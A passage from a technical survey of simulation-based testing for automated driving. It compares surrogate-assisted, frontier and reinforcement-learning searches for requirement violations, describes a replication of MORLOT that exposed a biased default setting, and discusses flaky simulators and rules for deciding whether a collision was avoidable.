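The 587 earlier results helped SAMOTA only at first, and after 80 minutes the version that began without them had caught up. Early in the search, that version trailed MOSA because its surrogates had so little data. Simulating 587 scenarios at five minutes each takes about 49 hours, which isn't worthwhile just for a two-hour search, but the results are useful if they already exist from earlier tests.

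Ul Haq and colleagues expect SAMOTA's lead to shrink with a longer budget, though they consider much longer budgets unrealistic. Whether such budgets are realistic depends on the tester's hardware. Six machines can simulate a generation of six scenarios in about five minutes, so MOSA could complete 576 generations over a 48-hour weekend, using only real simulation results.

### Further evidence on surrogates

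Ling and Menzies compared an adapted version of SAMOTA with their own method, GenClu, on five open-source models of cyber-physical systems built in Simulink, a tool for designing controllers. GenClu generates many random tests, groups similar ones, simulates one test from each group and continues with the best groups. Ling and Menzies planted artificial faults in the models and counted how many each method's tests revealed. GenClu did as well as SAMOTA or better, and it finished in minutes while SAMOTA took hours.

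This is a reason not to assume that a more elaborate search finds more, but it doesn't contradict the Pylot result. GenClu checked outputs for general signs of trouble, such as rapid oscillation, and the experiment measured planted faults instead of violated safety requirements. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) reports two replications, on an industrial driver-assistance system and on Simulink models, but its own authors developed the surrogate methods it replicates. It also calls for rethinking the measures used to evaluate such methods.

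The choice of measure determines the outcome in the experiments of Sorokin and colleagues. They compared full simulation, a surrogate-assisted search modelled on work by Jodat and colleagues, and their own method, SimFusion. The surrogate-assisted search skips the simulation when the predicted score is clearly a pass or a fail. SimFusion instead predicts whether a fast, simplified simulator and a detailed one would give the same verdict, and uses the fast one when it predicts that they would agree.

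Two of the three test cases check how Autoware Mini responds to a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in. In the third, FrenetiX, a conventional motion planner, changes lanes on a motorway. The table shows averages over six sessions. A failure counts only if the detailed simulator confirmed it. "Kinds" is the share of failure types that a method found. Each type is a cluster of similar failures from the pooled results of all the methods.

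| Case | Full simulation | Surrogate search | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian: failures (kinds) | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in: failures (kinds) | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Lane change: failures (kinds) | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

In the pedestrian case, the surrogate search found twice as many failures as full simulation but far fewer kinds, apparently because it had learned one dangerous region well and kept returning to it. A tester who only counted failures would draw the wrong conclusion, because developers learn little more from a hundred near-copies of one collision than from the first. In the cut-in case, the surrogate search found both fewer failures and fewer kinds than full simulation.

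The fast simulator alone did badly, finding no confirmed failures in the cut-in case in about 600 tests per session. Searching in a simplified simulator and then repeating the worst cases in a detailed one is risky because the simplified one can miss a whole class of failures. SimFusion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of those in the pedestrian case and 16% in the lane-change case failed.

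SimFusion also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware. Spreading those hours over six sessions of the pedestrian case raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one session, it rises to about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds that full simulation needs without training. The method saves time when testers repeat the search, for example for each new software version, as long as the two simulators still agree in the same places. Sorokin and colleagues did not include random search in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how much the evolutionary part contributed.

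### Scenarios on either side of a failure

Developers can't tell from a list of failures how far the system was from ordinary conditions when it failed. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) look for pairs of nearly identical scenarios in which the system passes one and fails the other. They call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. Their tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs that are far from one another, to cover as much of the frontier as possible.

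In their driving experiment, a scenario is a road whose shape depends on ten control points. The search starts from roads on which the car stays in its lane. It copies a road, changes one of the copies slightly, and continues to change one or the other. Two scores guide it:

- The first rewards a pair for differing from the pairs already in the archive and penalises it for differences between its own two roads.
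- The second multiplies the two roads' margins, where a margin is half the lane's width minus the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane. DeepJanus tries to make this product small, and replaces it with −1 once it is no longer positive.

Suppose the lane is 4 m wide and the car strays up to 1.5 m from the centre on one road and 1.8 m on the other. The margins are 0.5 and 0.2 m, and their product is 0.1. If a change to the second road makes the car stray 2.3 m, that road's margin becomes −0.3 m, the product turns negative and the pair lies on the frontier. If the car fails on both roads, the product is positive again, which steers the search back towards the boundary instead of towards ever more extreme roads.

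Riccio and Tonella trained two versions of a steering network for the BeamNG simulator, a poor one on a single wavy road and a good one on that road plus 30 varied roads. To judge whether a frontier road was realistic, they used American design guidelines, which require curves to have a radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 m) at 15 mph.

| Network | Roads on the failing side of the frontier | Of these, roads that meet the guidelines |
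|---|---|---|
| Good | 142 | 1 |
| Poor | 229 | 56 |

The good network failed on only one acceptable road, which exceeded the minimum radius by just 11 cm; its other failures were on roads that should not be built. The poor network failed on 56 acceptable roads, each paired with a similar road it could handle so that developers could compare the two. Counting all failing roads, 142 against 229, would have shown a much smaller difference between the networks.

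The guidelines covered only the sharpness of curves, on dry roads in clear daylight, so the result doesn't show that the good network is safe in general. Riccio and Tonella also proposed comparing networks by the average distance between their frontier roads and a straight road. The difference in that distance was less convincing, since it was statistically significant for the passing roads (p = 0.018) but not for the failing ones (p = 0.093).

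One DeepJanus search with 12 pairs and 100 generations, as in the driving experiment, simulates about 1,200 new roads. At five minutes per road, the search would take 100 hours, so the method suits short, fast simulations.

### Drones, robots and language models

Ul Haq and colleagues point out that SAMOTA does not depend on driving, and they name drones as a next step. For a delivery drone, the search could vary the wind and the position and height of obstacles, and score each scenario by the drone's smallest distance to any obstacle. The search would need a constraint that leaves a flyable route to the landing pad. Otherwise it would soon block every route and count the drone's failure to arrive as a violation.

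A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model also receives an instruction in words, such as "put the red cup on the shelf". A search can shift object positions, lighting and camera angle by 5% because they are numbers, but it can't change an instruction that way. A language model could instead mutate the instruction by rewording it. The tester then has to check that the meaning has stayed the same, because otherwise the robot may be failing at a different task from the one being tested.

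Language models could also propose whole driving scenarios, for instance from accident reports. They seem best suited to choosing the manoeuvres in an abstract scenario, and a numerical search can then look for the most dangerous gaps and speeds. Each proposal still needs a simulation and a validity check. Because a language model might mostly reproduce accidents that developers have already tested, it should be compared with random search using the same number of simulations.

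### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start testing any system with a few dozen random or evenly spread scenarios. If several of them violate a requirement, the developers have something to fix before anyone sets up a more complicated search. If none do, the runs can still serve as SAMOTA's first database, but on their own they are weak evidence that the system meets its requirements. For example, 24 random runs have an 8% chance of missing a violation that occurs in one scenario out of ten.

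The next step depends mainly on how many simulations the tester can run. MOSA and FITEST are simple to set up and use only results from actual simulations, but they need enough time for well over five generations. FITEST is the better choice when several requirements are likely to be violated early, since it then runs fewer simulations per generation. For a single requirement with a graded score, falsification is enough.

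Surrogates are worth the extra work when each simulation takes minutes and the budget is a few hours. They need scores that change gradually with the scenario, because a yes/no score, such as the one for traffic lights, gives them almost nothing to learn from until the first violation. Testers who use surrogates should count the kinds of failure as well as the total, and set aside some runs for random scenarios, which can reveal a dangerous region that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe.

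## Searching by changing the environment during a run

A scenario fixed in advance can't respond to what the system under test does, so a car that slows down early can prevent the planned situation from occurring. A program that monitors the run can send a pedestrian into the road when the car is, for example, 15 metres away.

Ul Haq and colleagues describe a longer example. The program makes it rain, which reduces the tyres' grip, and then thickens the fog. Next it lets the vehicle in front pull away, so the ego vehicle detects no obstacle and speeds up. Finally, it makes the vehicle in front brake abruptly. This last step is dangerous only if the ego vehicle has sped up, which a program can't check if it writes the whole sequence before the run.

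The TransFuser experiment has 17 possible actions at each step and up to 2,500 steps, which allows about 10³⁰⁷⁶ sequences. MOSA and FITEST, the evolutionary algorithms from the previous section, have to choose a complete sequence and run it to get its final scores, and those scores don't show which actions mattered.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning lets a program, called an agent, learn by trial and error which actions pay off in which situations. In this kind of testing, the agent controls the environment, while the driving system stays as it is. Each step of a run goes like this:

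1. The agent observes the state, such as the weather and the positions and speeds of the vehicles and the pedestrian.
2. It chooses an action, such as slowing the vehicle in front.
3. The simulator moves everything forward by one step.
4. The agent receives a reward, which is usually higher the closer the system comes to breaking a requirement.

The agent tries to maximise total future reward, because an action that looks harmless now may set up a collision later. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

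The theory assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the state left out the speed of the vehicle in front, the agent couldn't tell a parked vehicle from a moving one.

### Adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems

Researchers applied this idea to aircraft before they applied it to cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020).

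A hostile enough environment can make almost any system fail. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They need a model that gives the probability p(x | s) of each random disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, in state s. Experts can supply this model, or a program can learn it from data. The search then maximises the product of these probabilities over the run, on the condition that the run ends in a failure. The agent's rewards are

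- log p(x | s) at each step before the end;
- a fixed bonus R_E at the end if the system has failed;
- −d at the end if it hasn't, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. If three disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01, and their natural logarithms add up to about −4.6, which is the natural logarithm of 0.01.

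The bonus has to be large enough, or the agent will choose likely near misses over unlikely failures. Suppose a near miss has d = 50 and logarithms that add up to −20, for a total of −70, while the logarithms for a collision add up to −90. With no bonus the near miss scores higher, but a bonus of 100 raises the collision's score to 10. Once the agent has found a failure, it can increase its score only by making the failure more likely, not more severe.

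Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent couldn't observe the full state of the simulation. They had the agent choose seeds, which are numbers that set the simulator's random number generator. The same seed in the same situation always produces the same disturbance. The agent doesn't know what a seed will do until it tries it, but it can return to any earlier situation by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led to it.

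The agent explores these seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences it has tried. At each point it must decide whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one. It tries a new one only if it has fewer than kN^a seeds there, where N is the number of visits so far and k and a are settings. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, it will have about ten seeds after 100 visits. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest value of

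Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is how often the agent has tried it, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 10 and the agent has tried one seed 95 times with an average of −40 and another five times with an average of −45. The formula gives −37.8 and −35.4, so the agent tries the second seed again because it has little evidence about it.

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems by running both in parallel and rewarding the agent when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. They used this to look for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. Developers could use it to check whether a retrained driving network has become worse at anything.

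Adaptive stress testing has also found failures in software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that it found more failures than random simulation or the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts random sampling towards failures. The failures it found were also more severe and relatively more likely.

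### From aircraft to cars

Giamattei and colleagues summarise how the approach came to be used for automated driving. In 2018, Koren and colleagues added deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions, and used it to search for collisions at pedestrian crossings. In 2019, Corso and colleagues changed the reward to favour varied failures that the car could have avoided.

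DeepCollision, by Lu and colleagues, is designed only to cause collisions. Its agent observes 12 variables, including the colour of the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's position and speed, and chooses from 52 actions that set the weather, the time of day and the general behaviour of other road users, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The reward is an estimated probability of collision that accounts for speeds as well as distances. Lu and colleagues tested the driving system Apollo in LGSVL, a simulator that has not been maintained since early 2022, so repeating their experiment would now be difficult.

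### How MORLOT works

DeepCollision treats every collision as the same kind of success, so it doesn't search specifically for a violation of each requirement. In 2023, Ul Haq and colleagues presented a method that does, called MORLOT (Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing). It combines reinforcement learning with the archive that MOSA and FITEST use.

MORLOT uses Q-learning, which stores its experience in a Q-table. The table has a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, estimating the total future reward after taking that action in that state. MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement, because the best action for causing a collision may not be the best one for making the car late. The algorithm works as follows:

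1. Mark every requirement as open, and start with an empty archive.
2. Reset the simulation to its initial state.
3. Observe the state. With probability ε, choose a random action. Otherwise, find the open requirement with the highest reward at the previous step, and choose the best action in that requirement's table.
4. Carry out the action, collect a reward for each requirement, and update all the tables.
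5. If the run has violated a requirement, close that requirement and store the sequence of states and actions in the archive, keeping only the shortest sequence for each requirement.
6. Return to step 3 until the run ends, and then to step 2 until the time is up.

After each action, Q-learning corrects the table with

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Ul Haq and colleagues set α to 0.01 and γ to 0.9.

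The reward for a violation is 1,000,000. If the table contains only zeros when a collision occurs, the last action before it gets a value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The action before that gains nothing yet. If a later run passes through the same two states, the earlier action gets 0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 90, plus a little for its own reward. The collision therefore affects the values of earlier actions one step at a time, and only if the agent keeps returning to exactly the same states.

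The agent begins with random actions. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first 20% of the time budget, then stays there. MORLOT also keeps updating the tables of closed requirements, because testers might reuse them for the next version of the driving system. Ul Haq and colleagues left this reuse to future work.

### The 2023 evaluation

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn in CARLA. They ran each method for ten four-hour sessions per road. The table shows in how many of the ten sessions random search and MORLOT found a violation of each requirement.

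| Requirement | Straight: random / MORLOT | Left turn: random / MORLOT | Right turn: random / MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 / 5 | 8 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Hit no vehicle | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| Hit no pedestrian | 7 / 10 | 3 / 8 | 6 / 9 |
| Hit no static object | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Arrive in time | 8 / 5 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 6 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |

The columns add up to an average of 3.1, 2.9 and 2.4 requirements violated per session on the three roads with MORLOT, and 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9 with random search. The differences were statistically significant. Random search did better only at making the car late, and only on the straight road and the left turn. MOSA and FITEST were no better than random search, and MOSA was significantly worse on the right turn.

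The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles. Random search, MOSA and FITEST caused none in 90 sessions, while MORLOT caused at least one in 22 of its 30. In one of its tests, the vehicle in front stopped abruptly and slowly left the camera's view before the ego vehicle hit it. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the vehicle in front well enough to cause such collisions.

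### The replication

Giamattei and colleagues found another explanation in the published code. A setting called "RL", which the documentation did not originally mention, determines how the program detects violations. If it is false, the program checks a random run using both the distances that the simulator reports and the simulator's sensors for collisions and lane departures, but if it is true, the program uses only the distances. The setting should be false for random search, but it was true by default.

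MORLOT wasn't affected, because its code sets the distance equal to the violation threshold whenever a sensor detects a violation. A detected crash therefore counted even if the logged distance never quite reached zero. With the default setting, the same crash didn't count for random search.

Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random search 20 times on each road. The table shows the average number of violations per session, including repeated violations of the same requirement.

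| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random search and MORLOT did not differ significantly on any road in how many requirements they caused the system to violate, or in how quickly they did so. Both always caused it to violate two to four of the six requirements. They also caused similar numbers of collisions with the vehicle in front, with 1.50 per session for random search and 1.40 for MORLOT on the straight road.

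The results for MORLOT and for random search without sensors matched those of the 2023 paper, so the violations MORLOT found are not in doubt, but the replication removes the evidence that learning helped to find them. Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun MOSA and FITEST, but they also caused no vehicle collisions in 2023, so the same setting may have affected them.

Testers can avoid this mistake by scoring all methods with the same program after the runs, using logs in the same format. They should also be suspicious when a simple method never finds a common type of failure. In this case, replaying a few of the random runs would probably have shown the collisions.

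### Why MORLOT learned so little

The 2023 paper describes rounding speeds to one decimal place and dividing the road into a 10 × 10 grid, so that similar situations count as the same state. According to Giamattei and colleagues, however, the program forms each state by joining the unrounded values of 19 variables. They found that the Q-tables grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the agent was nearly always in a state it had never visited, where the table contained no past experience to guide its choice of action.

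Rounding alone might not have been enough. Weather and fog can each take 41 values and the light source's position can take 61, which gives more than 100,000 combinations before counting vehicles. Forty-eight runs of 2,500 steps contain only 120,000 steps. The state also includes the ego vehicle's absolute position, so the agent can't apply what it learned at one point on the road to the same traffic situation further along.

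Tree search avoids this difficulty because it can return to earlier states by replaying the same seeds from the same starting point. This requires a simulator that repeats a run exactly.

Giamattei and colleagues also found problems with the rewards. The reward for lateness starts at its maximum and falls as the car drives on, almost regardless of what the agent does, and the reward for traffic lights is zero until a violation occurs. For the lane and the destination, they explain that the program subtracts the scaled distance from 1, so a larger distance earns a higher reward, although the printed formula seemed to have the opposite effect.

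The rule for choosing between requirements made matters worse. The average reward was 12.1 for the vehicle in front, 9.0 for the pedestrian, 6.8 for static objects, 1.7 for the lane and 0.8 for the destination. On the straight road, MORLOT usually closed the vehicle and pedestrian requirements first. Static objects then had the highest average reward of the open requirements, presumably because a car often passes close to signs and traffic lights in normal driving. So the agent spent the rest of its time trying, without success, to make TransFuser hit a static object.

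MORLOT was supposed to shift effort away from requirements that are impossible to violate, but a high reward doesn't mean that a violation is possible. A better rule might be to switch to another requirement when the current one's best score hasn't improved over the last ten runs.

### A deep Q-network with a misleading reward

Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a deep Q-network to see whether a better agent would help. This neural network takes the state as input and estimates the value of each action. It can use what it learned in one state when it reaches a similar one. It trains on random samples of stored steps, and a second copy of the network, which they update only occasionally, keeps the training targets stable.

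They tested it on one requirement, avoiding collisions with the vehicle in front, and ended a run early if the ego vehicle overtook that vehicle. They again ran 20 four-hour sessions per road and compared the network with Q-learning and random search, this time with sensors.

On the straight road and the right turn, the deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as either Q-learning or random search. On the straight road, it also found its first collision an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer collisions than both. Q-learning was no better than random search on any road, even with only one requirement to test, which suggests that the problem with its states alone was enough to stop it from learning.

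The left turn shows how a reasonable reward can fail to produce the intended result. At each step, the agent earned 1 divided by the distance between the two vehicles, up to about 100, and it earned 1,000,000 for a collision. It learned to steer the vehicle in front so that it moved back towards the ego vehicle, and the distance shrank over the session as intended. The two vehicles still rarely collided, although the same behaviour did lead to collisions on the right turn.

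Discounting quickly reduces the value of even a 1,000,000 reward for a future collision. With γ = 0.9, as in MORLOT, a steady reward of 12 per step for staying close is worth 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120, while a collision 86 steps ahead is worth 1,000,000 × 0.9⁸⁶, or about 116. The agent would do better to stay close than to work towards a collision that far away, and collisions may be further away still, since a run can last 2,500 steps. A discount factor closer to 1 would make distant collisions count for more, though it can also make learning slower and less stable.

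Random search did well on the left turn because of the road's layout. Only four of the 17 actions affect the vehicle in front, and random changes to its steering tend to cancel out. After 100 random actions, the steering has typically changed by only about 3% of its maximum. The vehicle in front therefore drives almost straight where the road bends, hits an obstacle, and stops with its tail in the lane. TransFuser then runs into it.

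Most collisions on all three roads were of this kind, with the vehicle in front stopped and partly blocking the lane. The extra collisions that the deep Q-network caused therefore mainly exposed the same weakness again. The reward also ignored how likely a sequence was, so the agent was not penalised for making a driver crash into an obstacle on purpose. Adding the log p(x | s) term from adaptive stress testing would favour more ordinary causes, such as a breakdown, but testers would first need a model of how often those causes occur.

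### Fewer and larger decisions

Giamattei and colleagues recommend several changes to the agent:

- describing other vehicles by their position relative to the ego vehicle;
- choosing manoeuvres such as "change lane" instead of small changes in steering;
- waiting several simulation steps before choosing the next action, so that the reward reflects the effect of the last one;
- rewarding the probability of a collision instead of a short distance.

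Wu and colleagues, who compared averaged and separate scores for interdependent requirements, used an agent with the first three of these features. It controls two other vehicles in CARLA. Each can keep its lane, change lane to the left or right, accelerate, slow down or brake hard, which gives 12 possible actions. The simulator's autopilot carries out the chosen manoeuvre over 40 simulation steps before the agent chooses again. The agent makes five choices per run, so there are 12⁵ = 248,832 possible sequences. The state contains 40 numbers, including the distance and relative speed between the ego vehicle and each of the others.

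The method with averaged scores uses DeepCollision's code. The method with separate scores uses envelope Q-learning, in which the network estimates a separate value for each requirement. Each training run has its own weights for the requirements, and the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these values. For example, braking hard might have values of 0.8 for reducing the distance and 0.2 for making the ride uncomfortable, while changing lane has 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.5 each, the sums are 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent changes lane. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they are 0.68 and 0.42, so it brakes. Training with many different weights may be one reason this method produced more varied scenarios.

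Wu and colleagues trained each agent for 1,200 runs and then evaluated it on another 100. They did this for ten pairs of requirements on six roads, with the driving system Interfuser. Overall, keeping separate scores for the two requirements and averaging them caused collisions about equally often. But when one requirement was to match the speed of the surrounding traffic and the other was comfort or completing the route, the odds of a collision in a run were 12 to 13 times as high with separate scores as with averaging.

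Averaging did better in the pairs that included time to collision. Neither method produced measurable violations of this requirement, so only the other requirement in each pair was left to optimise. Wu and colleagues suggest that Interfuser controls time to collision strictly, but their measure may also explain the lack of violations. They take the shortest time to collision in each of the agent's steps, average these values over the run, and count a violation only if the average is below one second. Values of 5, 5, 5 and 0 seconds average 3.75, so a run that ends in a crash can pass. The formal definition of a violation avoids this problem because it uses the worst value in the run.

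The other thresholds also affect what the violation counts mean. A run is classed as uncomfortable if the largest change in acceleration, again averaged over the steps, exceeds 0.9 m/s³, and any departure from the permitted speed range is a violation. Many of the reported violations may therefore be mild, and the collision counts are easier to interpret.

In a pilot study, both methods did significantly better than random search, so Wu and colleagues left random search out of the main experiment. The pilot result supports the view that larger decisions and relative positions help, though the researchers didn't test those features separately. Because random search needs no training, testers who want to find out whether training is worthwhile should give random search the same 1,300 runs and count the failures the agent finds while learning.

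### When to use a reactive search

An agent that learns from scratch is hard to justify for a single four-hour session. MORLOT's ε takes 48 minutes to fall to 0.1, and the deep Q-network was no better than random search for about the first 50 minutes. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when testers can reuse a trained agent on later versions of the system, or when simulations are fast enough for thousands of runs.

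A test doesn't need learning to react to the system, either. A tester can write a rule that triggers an event during the run, such as "when the gap falls below g metres, the vehicle in front brakes at b m/s²", and let an ordinary search choose g and b. SAMOTA couldn't be used in the TransFuser comparison because a surrogate model can hardly predict the outcome of 2,500 separate actions, but it could search for g and b. However, the tester has to think of the rule first, so an agent is more useful when a failure depends on a combination of events that nobody has thought of.

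## Checking that a reported violation is real

A search ends with a list of runs in which the oracle recorded a violation. Some of these runs reveal faults in the system under test. In others, the simulator behaved oddly, no driver could have prevented the collision, or the developers already know about the failure. Engineers should start with the easiest check, which is to rerun the scenario in the simulator. This takes minutes of computer time, whereas repeating the scenario with a physical car requires a test track and a dummy pedestrian.

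### Flaky simulations

A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others even though neither the scenario nor the system has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 1,000 random scenarios ten times each in most of their setups, but used only 100 scenarios for TransFuser because each of its runs took 12 minutes. The table shows the percentage of scenarios with mixed verdicts.

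| Driving system and simulator | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of static objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Pylot in CARLA | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, with traffic | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, alone on a single-lane road | 0.9 | – | – | – |

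The last two rows cover the same driver in the same simulator, so a low rate in a simple setup does not mean the rate will be low in a busier one.

Amini and colleagues fixed the random seeds and made each simulator wait for the driving system at every step, which should have produced identical runs. They also found no randomness in the networks' outputs. They did not establish why the runs still differed, but they suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving system, and the random noise that both simulators add to camera images.

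Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, add other possible causes. The makers of CARLA's game engine may have prioritized fast graphics over repeatability. Rounding can also make runs differ, because the order of addition can change a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If parallel processes add numbers in a different order each time, a car may end up in a very slightly different place.

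Such differences can grow enough to change a test's outcome. In one of their scenarios, the ego vehicle and a red car reach a four-way junction together. Across repeats, the ego vehicle sometimes got through safely and sometimes hit the red car, and sometimes the two cars blocked each other.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a later relative of TransFuser, and classed 40 of them (31%) as potentially flaky. Their broad definition includes scenarios in which the car fails every time but the number of violations changes. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in every repeat, but a software bug made CARLA report between zero and five collisions. Collisions with other vehicles varied most between repeats, and the results for pedestrian collisions never changed.

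None of the 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was flaky. But those scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, and a different program drove the car. The CARLA version was also old, and newer releases are claimed to be more repeatable.

Sometimes the variation comes from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes software that assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm makes random choices, so the same calls can bring different lifts even though the simulator is deterministic. Passengers would experience that variation too, so testers shouldn't remove it.

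*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and leaves them out of its dataset. Amini and colleagues argue against discarding flaky tests. Two of them watched videos of ten repeats for each of 40 flaky scenarios. Only one scenario had a repeat that broke the laws of physics (the street disappeared from under the car). In 11, a vehicle went out of control, usually by starting to spin. The other 28 showed believable driving that differed from run to run. If a car hits another vehicle in three believable runs out of ten, developers should look at the problem.

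### How many repeats are enough

If a scenario fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, n repeats all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure that occurs in half of all runs therefore has a one-in-eight chance of not appearing in three repeats.

| Chance of failure per run | Three repeats all pass | Ten repeats all pass | Repeats needed to see a failure with 95% probability |
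|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |

A test that passes ten repeats in a row could still have a failure rate of about 25%. That rate is too high when the failure is a car hitting a pedestrian, so testers shouldn't delete a violation just because a few repeats passed.

The run that the search reported should not count towards a scenario's failure rate, because the search selected that run because it failed. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of failing. Running each one once produces about ten failures. Repeating each of those ten scenarios ten times produces about one failure in 100 runs, which is the correct rate of 1%.

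Repeating every scenario during the search is wasteful. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random Pylot scenarios once each, 19 violated the requirement to keep clear of other vehicles. With ten runs per scenario, 66 did, but this took 10,000 simulations. At the single-run rate, running 10,000 different scenarios once each would have revealed about 190 violations. It is better to search with single runs and repeat only the scenarios that fail or come close to failing.

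They also trained classifiers to predict from a scenario's settings and first scores whether it was flaky, and reran the scenario only as long as the classifier predicted that it was. On Pylot, this cut the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631, though it did not find scores quite as low. Each combination of simulator and driving system needs its own classifier, and training one takes many repeated runs.

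Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, that takes 25 hours, which is much longer than a four-hour search but reasonable for a simulator that a team will use for months.

### Avoidable collisions

A collision may happen every time a test is repeated and still be unavoidable. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a method that counts any collision as critical. The method's users then concluded that the pedestrian was to blame in some of the collisions it found. Other methods search directly for avoidable collisions, such as a 2020 method by Calò and colleagues cited in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

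Testers need a rule for deciding what was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions in CARLA, calls a collision avoidable if either of these conditions held at any sampled moment in a period before the impact:

- the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side;
- the space ahead exceeded v²/2a + 1.5 metres, where v is the car's speed and a is 6.5 m/s².

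At 50 km/h, the second condition requires about 16 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, and half a second would add 7 metres. The phrase "at any sampled moment" also makes it easier for a collision to count as avoidable. If a child runs out from behind a van, the road ahead may have been clear a second earlier, so the rule, taken literally, could class the collision as avoidable. In one of the paper's setups, 40% of the collisions were avoidable by this rule when CARLA's autopilot drove, and 84% when a version of TransFuser did.

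*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) uses visibility instead, and counts a collision as avoidable if the camera and the laser scanner both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before impact, or 2.7 of the last three seconds. This is ample time at the study's speed of 3 m/s, but a fast car may need longer. Testers who use this rule should take visibility from the simulator's own record of the scene. If they take it from the perception network's detections, a collision with a pedestrian in plain view will be classed as unavoidable when the network overlooks the pedestrian.

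Replaying the scenario with a different driver is more direct. For example, the tester can make the car brake at full power half a second after the pedestrian comes into view. If the car stops in time, the collision was avoidable. If it doesn't, swerving or approaching more slowly might still have worked. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car can therefore stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h. If parked vans lined the street, the fault may have been the system's choice of speed.

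### Responsibility and unlikely behaviour

Responsibility depends on who broke a rule, so it can differ from avoidability. For two cars travelling at 72 km/h, the safe-distance formula with a one-second delay gives 20 metres. Suppose another car cuts in 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and immediately brakes hard, and the ego vehicle hits it. The other driver is responsible because they removed the safe gap. If the ego vehicle instead stays 12 metres behind for ten seconds before the other car brakes, it shares the blame because it had time to restore the gap.

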